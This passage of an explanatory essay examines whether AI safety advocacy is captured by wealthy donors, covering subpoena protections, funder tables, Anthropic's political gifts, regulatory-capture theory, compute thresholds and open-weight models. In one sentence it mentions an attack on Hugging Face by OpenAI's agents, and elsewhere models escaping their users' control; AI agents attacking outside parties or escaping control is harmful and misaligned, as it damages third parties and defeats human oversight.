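Federal law also makes it a crime for the president, the vice president, their staff and most cabinet members to ask the Internal Revenue Service to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. Tax officials who receive such a request must report it to an inspector general. But the attorney general is exempt from the ban, and it is unclear whether a president who publicly demands that a group lose its tax exemption has made a "request". The Justice Department, which answers to the president, would have to bring any prosecution. These limits make the law more likely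 to deter a cautious official from passing on an order than to punish the person who gave it.

Most states have laws against lawsuits meant to silence speech. California's lets a defendant ask a judge to dismiss a weak case early and make the plaintiff pay the legal fees. In 2024, a judge dismissed X's suit against another critic, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, partly under that law. X sued Media Matters in a federal court in Texas, where judges do not apply the state's equivalent, and Congress has never passed a national version. These laws could not help Encode because OpenAI had not sued it.

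The main protection against abusive subpoenas is the judge's control over discovery. Lawyers must avoid placing an undue burden on people outside the case, and a judge can cancel or narrow a demand, suspend the deadline while considering it, and penalise lawyers who ignore the rule. Courts also give some protection to a political group's internal communications and lists of supporters. But a judge usually gets involved only if somebody complains, and by then the group has probably paid for a lawyer. Grimmelmann suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the non-profits' legal fees. Requiring large companies to pay these fees whenever they subpoena a small group outside the case would make speculative demands more expensive, while still letting companies pursue evidence they need.

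Without such a rule, donors could pay for a lawyer to serve many small groups. A letter of objection cost $7,500 in the earlier example, so $150,000 a year could cover responses to 20 subpoenas if none went further than the letter. This funding would also make the groups more dependent on the few rich people who already fund most of their work.

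## The charge that safety advocacy is itself captured by wealth

Safety groups that need rich donors to pay their lawyers are open to the same accusation they make against the AI industry, that wealth has captured it. Critics say that rich donors created much of the safety movement, that Anthropic makes money from the rules it supports, and that talk of catastrophe serves to keep out small firms and open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). People often treat these claims as one, but each needs its own evidence. For example, billionaires could fund a movement whose proposed rules would cost them money, and a company could profit from a rule that was good for everybody.

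### Who makes the charge

David Sacks has argued that billionaires financed the movement and that Anthropic is seeking regulatory capture. In an exchange reported in 404 Media's *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke*, he accused the company of trying to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states". Some Republican senators reacted similarly to the warnings of September 2026. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) quotes Ted Cruz saying the warnings appeared to be "rent-seeking by giant companies". Rick Scott, a former governor of Florida, said that businesses that had asked him to regulate them had wanted to avoid competition.

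Marc Andreessen made the argument about small firms in his June 2023 essay, warning of a cartel of government-approved AI vendors protected from start-ups and open-source rivals. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng made similar arguments that October. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups and Meta was giving away its models, so both companies also had money at stake.

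Bass (2026) made a strong version of this charge in a post on X. Bass argues that Dustin Moskovitz's foundation holds Anthropic shares and funds both groups that warn about AI and groups that would help to regulate it, so when Anthropic grows and its shares rise, there is more money for both. Bass concludes that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is on Anthropic's payroll. That is an exaggeration, because a grant from a shareholder's foundation is not a salary from the company, but the concern about incentives does not depend on it.

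Critics on the left also object to the donors' influence, but they want more regulation, not less. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who want more control over AI companies, argued in 2024 that wealthy believers in a group of futurist ideologies had shaped AI research, and that their interest in distant catastrophes drew attention away from people whom AI already harms. Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank, responded to a new Anthropic charity programme by calling for stricter government regulation and for governments to do their own research on AI (Fortune (2026)).

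### What the donors built

The claim that rich donors created much of the movement is largely true of its organisations. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates what the main funders give. Its figures are partly guesses, and some money appears in more than one row.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
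| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Various donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
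| All funders listed | | About $550 million | About $1.8 billion |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, therefore supplied about 72 per cent of the 2025 total, and its figure includes only published grants. In a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of its staff explains that besides considering applications, it looks for gaps in the field, recruits people to found groups that would fill them, and helps those groups start. Examples of projects it wanted included a scorecard for AI companies and more outside auditors.

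However, the worry about losing control of machines predates the donors. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener warned about it in the 1950s and 1960s. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, left a well-paid job at Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Money better explains why there are hundreds of AI safety organisations than why people are worried about AI.

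Some of this money has funded people who work on government policy. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for fellows to work on technology policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. That December, Politico reported that the think tank RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI in the same year that it received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy. This is probably the best evidence that safety donors' money influenced a federal policy. It doesn't show that the donors asked for any particular clause, and RAND had advised governments for decades without their money. But safety advocates would surely object if a think tank funded by Andreessen had helped write an order weakening AI rules, and they should accept the same objection here.

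Donors also pay for journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places fellows in newsrooms, and Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, cited the center's backing as part of the case that groups warning about AI are less independent than they appear. Readers should know who pays a reporter's salary, but knowing this doesn't show whether the funding changes the reporting. One test is whether funded outlets criticise their own side. Transformer, a Tarbell Center publication that covers AI politics, criticised Public First Action for keeping its donors secret. It found that at least $5.5 million from hidden donors had reached the group's super PACs by April 2026, and judged Leading the Future more open about who was paying for its election spending.

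### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Some safety donors also helped build the companies they worry about. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, invested early in DeepMind, sat on its board, and later led Anthropic's first big funding round, according to Wikipedia's *Jaan Tallinn*. Moskovitz gave money to OpenAI when it was a non-profit, fell out with its leaders, and became one of Anthropic's earliest investors. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) shows that Coefficient holds AI investments of its own and has promised some of the proceeds to a charity that buys mosquito nets.

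Suppose a foundation owns $5 billion of shares in one AI company and gives $36 million to a group that studies the company's models. (Redwood Research, which helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, has a Coefficient grant of that size.) If the group published a finding that cut the share price by 1 per cent, it would cost the foundation $50 million, more than the grant. The foundation might not mind, and the group might not care if it did, but the same arrangement would be unacceptable for a bank's auditor.

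The problem is growing because Anthropic's founders and staff are becoming donors. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the share prices of the companies under scrutiny. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the effective altruism movement's own forum, asks what happens when an AI company's workforce becomes the main source of money for the groups meant to oversee it.

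Moskovitz's conduct counts against the idea that he funds warnings to enrich himself. He and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a non-profit in early 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to a New York Times report reproduced by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. As Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, Moskovitz said that the company "and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". An investor trying to raise the share price would be unlikely to say that on the day of the sale. But his spokesman would not name the non-profit, which makes it harder to check which groups benefit from the shares.

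Selling the shares would remove most of this conflict. Anthropic is now a public company, so a foundation can sell its stake once any restrictions on early investors expire and put the money into a broad index fund. Donors could then oversee Anthropic without losing a large part of their endowment whenever the company got into trouble.

### Anthropic's gifts

Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million for Public First Action in February, citing the misuse of AI and the possibility of models escaping their users' control. Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million in July and said that both gifts were for public education and policy work, and that the group could not use them to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

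No such restriction applies to personal gifts from the company's leaders and staff. Dario Amodei gave $1 million in May to the super PAC Public First, which may spend it for or against candidates (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026)). Citation Needed lists gifts from five other Anthropic employees, including just under $1 million from Peter Lofgren and $400,000 from Jan Leike, which bring the total to about $3.2 million. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* describes employees' direct gifts to candidates who favour stricter rules, such as Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53. A separate company committee, AnthroPAC, can take up to $5,000 a year from each employee and give to candidates of both parties (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers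 and Candidates* (2026)).

So Anthropic can truthfully say that its corporate gifts to Public First Action do not pay for election advertisements, although people with large holdings of its stock do pay for them. But when Public First said at the end of June that it had raised over $80 million, Anthropic had given only a quarter of that. Axios reports that $20 million had arrived in the previous ten days, starting around the time of Bores's defeat, and that organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's spending. Most of the other donors are unknown, so critics cannot prove that they have links to Anthropic, nor can the group easily rule this out.

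### How Anthropic could profit from regulation

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. Anthropic already employs people to test models and write safety plans. A law that requires all AI companies to do this adds little to Anthropic's expenses and somewhat more to those of a competitor that has neglected the work. The law also makes caution look normal, which helps a company that sells itself to banks and hospitals as the careful choice.

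Anthropic benefits more obviously from its positions on China. It supports tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and action against "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Both would hold back Chinese developers, whose cheap open-weight models compete with Anthropic's. But people who worry about national security commonly hold the same positions, so one cannot infer Anthropic's motives from the policies alone. Cases where its safety position conflicts with its commercial interest are more useful evidence.

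In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving businesses with Chinese majority owners, and an executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It also lost Pentagon work rather than drop its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Neither decision is what one would expect from a company that uses safety purely to make money, although both may have helped its reputation with customers and recruits.

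Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is mixed, but it also fits badly with the charge. The company lobbied against the bill's planned state agency. A company seeking high barriers to entry would have wanted the agency, because small rivals would have struggled to deal with it. Anthropic behaved like an ordinary firm that wanted lighter obligations for itself. By July 2026 it was asking for more than transparency, including independent evaluation, civil penalties, and government power to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Those demands could hurt its business badly, since its own models are among the likeliest to be blocked. They could also keep rivals out, depending on how legislators wrote them.

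### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, introduced the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory in a 1983 article. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for a regulation both groups want. The bootleggers, who would be embarrassed to ask for it openly, quietly supply the money and influence the Baptists lack. The theory depends on the Baptists being sincere, so the sincerity of safety advocates does not rebut the charge of capture.

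The details of a rule are more revealing, since the bootleggers care about the form it takes. Congress's 1977 changes to the Clean Air Act led regulators to require scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, on new coal power stations, even those burning low-sulphur western coal. Plants could often have cut pollution more cheaply by switching to western coal. Eastern mining interests, whose coal was high in sulphur, had joined environmentalists in supporting the requirement. A rule meant only to clean the air would have limited pollution and let each plant decide how to comply.

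The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that advocates have paid too little attention to the risk that AI companies will capture safety regulation. That risk is a good reason to design rules carefully but a weaker reason to reject them, because the industry's lobbyists may want no rules at all.

The $500 million revenue threshold in the state AI safety laws spares newcomers the main duties, which is the opposite of what an incumbent would want. If protective capture had shaped American AI safety law, one would expect it to include duties that do little for safety but are hard for newcomers to meet.

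#### What a fixed cost does to an entrant

A fixed cost hurts a small company more because it has less revenue to spread it over. Suppose one rule costs every company $5 million a year for a safety plan, reports and an audit, while a much stricter one costs $100 million for secure buildings, extensive testing and a licence. (These costs are illustrative.)

| Annual revenue | Cost of $5 million rule | Cost of $100 million rule |
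| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 million | 25% of revenue | 500% of revenue |
| $500 million | 1% | 20% |
| $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.5% |

Without an exemption, even the cheaper rule could ruin the smallest company. With a $500 million threshold, the smallest company owes nothing under either rule. A company just over the threshold pays 1 per cent of its revenue, which is 40 times the share the largest company pays but is unlikely to make it give up.

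California also puts some lighter duties on smaller companies if they train a model with more than 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so such a model would need about 70 million hours of chip time. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. If the lighter duties cost $500,000, they would add less than 0.4 per cent to the training bill. The price of computing power is a far larger obstacle to a new frontier developer than the law is.

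The charge of protectionism is therefore weak against the state laws, but it would be much stronger against the $100 million rule. A company with $500 million in revenue might well abandon frontier models if it had to spend a fifth of that on compliance, while the same expense would be only 0.5% of revenue for an incumbent with $20 billion. Several measures that safety advocates want, such as protecting models from foreign spies, are expensive and would cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. The danger may justify the cost, but advocates should admit that some of their proposals would reduce competition.

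Thresholds can also go out of date. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) warns that a threshold set at today's frontier will cover many more models later and eventually reach companies too small to comply. This is a problem for a rule based only on computing power. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations has no minimum revenue, and a developer would reach it after spending about $14 million at the prices above. The American revenue test largely avoids the problem. With 3 per cent inflation, $500 million in ten years would be worth about $370 million today, and a company with that much revenue is still large.

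### Open-weight models

The complaint about open-weight models is stronger. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for dangerous requests, block users and withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Ball notes that open developers therefore cannot guarantee some safety measures. A law that required every developer to monitor use would in effect ban open-weight models above its threshold, even if it never mentioned them.

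Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their money from closed models, so they would benefit from a law restricting open ones. Either concern for safety or commercial interest would lead a closed developer to support such a law, so its support is poor evidence of its motive. Ball, who supports special governance for frontier companies, thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the additional risks, but that this could change. Legislators could deal with the conflict of interest by asking people with no stake in closed models how much danger an open release would add.

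The enacted state laws require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk, however they distribute their models. They do not ban open releases. Meta has resisted much AI regulation and long championed open weights, but its revenue is far above the threshold, and it is not a small firm in need of protection.

### Safety work as a substitute for law

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge make nearly the reverse of Sacks's accusation. They argue that companies use safety and privacy techniques to escape regulation. A company might use encryption or artificial data to argue that an existing privacy law does not cover its handling of personal information. It might also publish evaluations of its models to persuade officials that voluntary standards, which companies control, are enough. Yew and Judge call this "anti-regulatory AI" because technology meant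 to protect people also weakens the law's power over its owners.

Their paper explains how the techniques can serve this purpose but does not measure how often regulators have backed off as a result. Its explanation still fits the history of SB 53, which made the developers' own voluntary plans compulsory. That result would have pleased a firm that wanted to avoid a ban on releasing dangerous models. On this account, the companies' support for transparency laws is corrosive capture and has little to do with the small firms Andreessen worries about.

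Ball proposes private governance to avoid the slowness and politics of a central regulator. The government would authorise several private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their users caused. Competition among the bodies would let the country try different approaches, and a small developer that found certification too expensive could go without it.

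The main weakness of Ball's plan is that developers would choose who certified them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take their mortgage securities to whichever rating agency was likely to give them the best grade. The plan includes government oversight and safeguards against this kind of race to the bottom, but the companies could lobby the overseers too. Smaller firms might also face the fixed cost anyway if customers and insurers insisted on certification. The plan still requires more of companies than the liability shield that OpenAI briefly supported in Illinois, since an outside body would have to approve their work first.

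### Who else wants these rules

Support for safety rules extends beyond Anthropic and the groups Moskovitz funds, which suggests that the rules are not mainly a product of the company's interests and his money. Pope Leo has called for governments to regulate AI companies more strictly, and Steve Bannon joined other conservatives in asking for mandatory testing. The tiny Midas Project was harder on OpenAI than many well-funded groups. Small protest groups such as PauseAI want to halt frontier development, which would badly hurt Anthropic's shareholders.

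Even with independent scientists, it is sometimes hard to tell whether funding has influenced their views. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, set up a non-profit in 2025 to develop safer AI, with money from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy among others. But he had publicly expressed alarm about AI two years earlier, so the donors were funding a scientist who already agreed with them, as companies often do when they fund academics. Such funding can still affect which scientists have large staffs and time to visit Washington.

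The large companies' behaviour is better evidence against the charge. Google, Meta and OpenAI had the most to gain from barriers to entry, yet they fought safety advocates over SB 1047, the strictest of the well-known state bills. Sam Altman's call for licences in May 2023 fits far better with Yandle's theory that businesses support moral campaigns for regulation when they stand to profit from it, but OpenAI did not keep pressing for a strict licensing law. The protectionist explanation is most plausible for a few months of 2023 and much less plausible afterwards.

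### Comparing the two sides' money

Sacks's figure of $1 billion for the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and the much smaller election-spending figures that advocates quote do not measure the same thing. Most safety philanthropy pays for research, training and salaries. A comparison with the industry's spending would have to include the companies' own research, public relations, policy staff and gifts to universities. Nobody has published a total for those, though it would certainly be large.

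Election money is easier to compare, but the ratio depends on what is counted. Leading the Future is about 1.8 times as large as Public First by the amounts the two networks announced in the spring and early summer of 2026, 2.7 times by their super PACs' receipts, and 1.4 times by their spending on candidates. Adding the $65 million in Meta's committees to the industry's side raises the ratio for receipts to almost five. Using out-of-date pages can badly distort the comparison. In October, Citation Needed showed that Public First's super PACs had raised $12.9 million and spent $23.3 million, presumably because super PACs report spending within a day or two but report most receipts later. Comparing that $12.9 million with the $80.8 million that Citation Needed eventually recorded for Leading the Future would suggest that the industry had raised more than six times as much.

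The industry has more election money than safety donors by every one of these measures, but safety donors also have substantial funds. Safety philanthropy is growing fast too. The OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million would make it one of the largest funders of AI safety in 2026, while OpenAI's president funds the main network opposing strict rules.

### Whether the two sides are equivalent

The two election networks have much the same structure and advertise in much the same way. Their stated policies also overlap more than one might expect of rivals. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that both want some safeguards, and that the head of Public First Action would accept federal preemption as part of a comprehensive law.

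Their financial interests are less alike. Brockman's fortune consists largely of shares in OpenAI, and Andreessen and Horowitz's firm invests across the industry. All three probably gain if AI develops quickly under light rules. Moskovitz's foundation would probably lose money in the slowdown he asks for. Amodei and his staff are in between, because they own shares in a frontier company and support rules that would bind it but might hurt competitors more. A donor who argues against their own financial interest deserves some extra credibility but may still be wrong, and a sincere billionaire with a mistaken theory can do as much damage as one protecting an investment.

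*Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) argues that philanthropy lets the very rich decide whether to act in the public interest, with almost no accountability, an objection that would apply to both sides. It estimates that taxpayers subsidise up to 73 cents of every dollar that an ultra-rich American gives to charity. This point counts more heavily against the safety side, because grants for research and education usually qualify for tax relief, while gifts to super PACs do not. Taxpayers who think AI risk is nonsense therefore help fund research on it.

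The political theorist Rob Reich partly defends foundations in *Just Giving* (2018). He agrees that their power is unaccountable, but thinks they can be justified if they fund long-term experiments that neither companies nor governments will pay for. Research on controlling advanced AI fitted this description well in 2015, when hardly anybody in government took the subject seriously. The defence is much weaker for campaign advertisements, which are not experiments and are aimed at the next election.

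Donors who pay for such advertisements usually answer that somebody has to. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 to Public First's super PAC, told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending. This is a strong practical argument, because if safety donors stopped, Leading the Future would still have its money and would be the only network legislators had to fear.

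But opposing money protects the public only on questions where the two sets of donors disagree. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Amodei worry most about catastrophe, so safety groups have far more money to work on rogue models than on AI that wrongly denies people jobs or loans. People who worry most about the second problem have no network of comparable size supporting them. Safety donors could reduce this distortion by giving some groups long-term grants that the donors cannot withdraw over a disagreement, and by disclosing their own shareholdings and political gifts. They could do both without waiting for Leading the Future to do the same.
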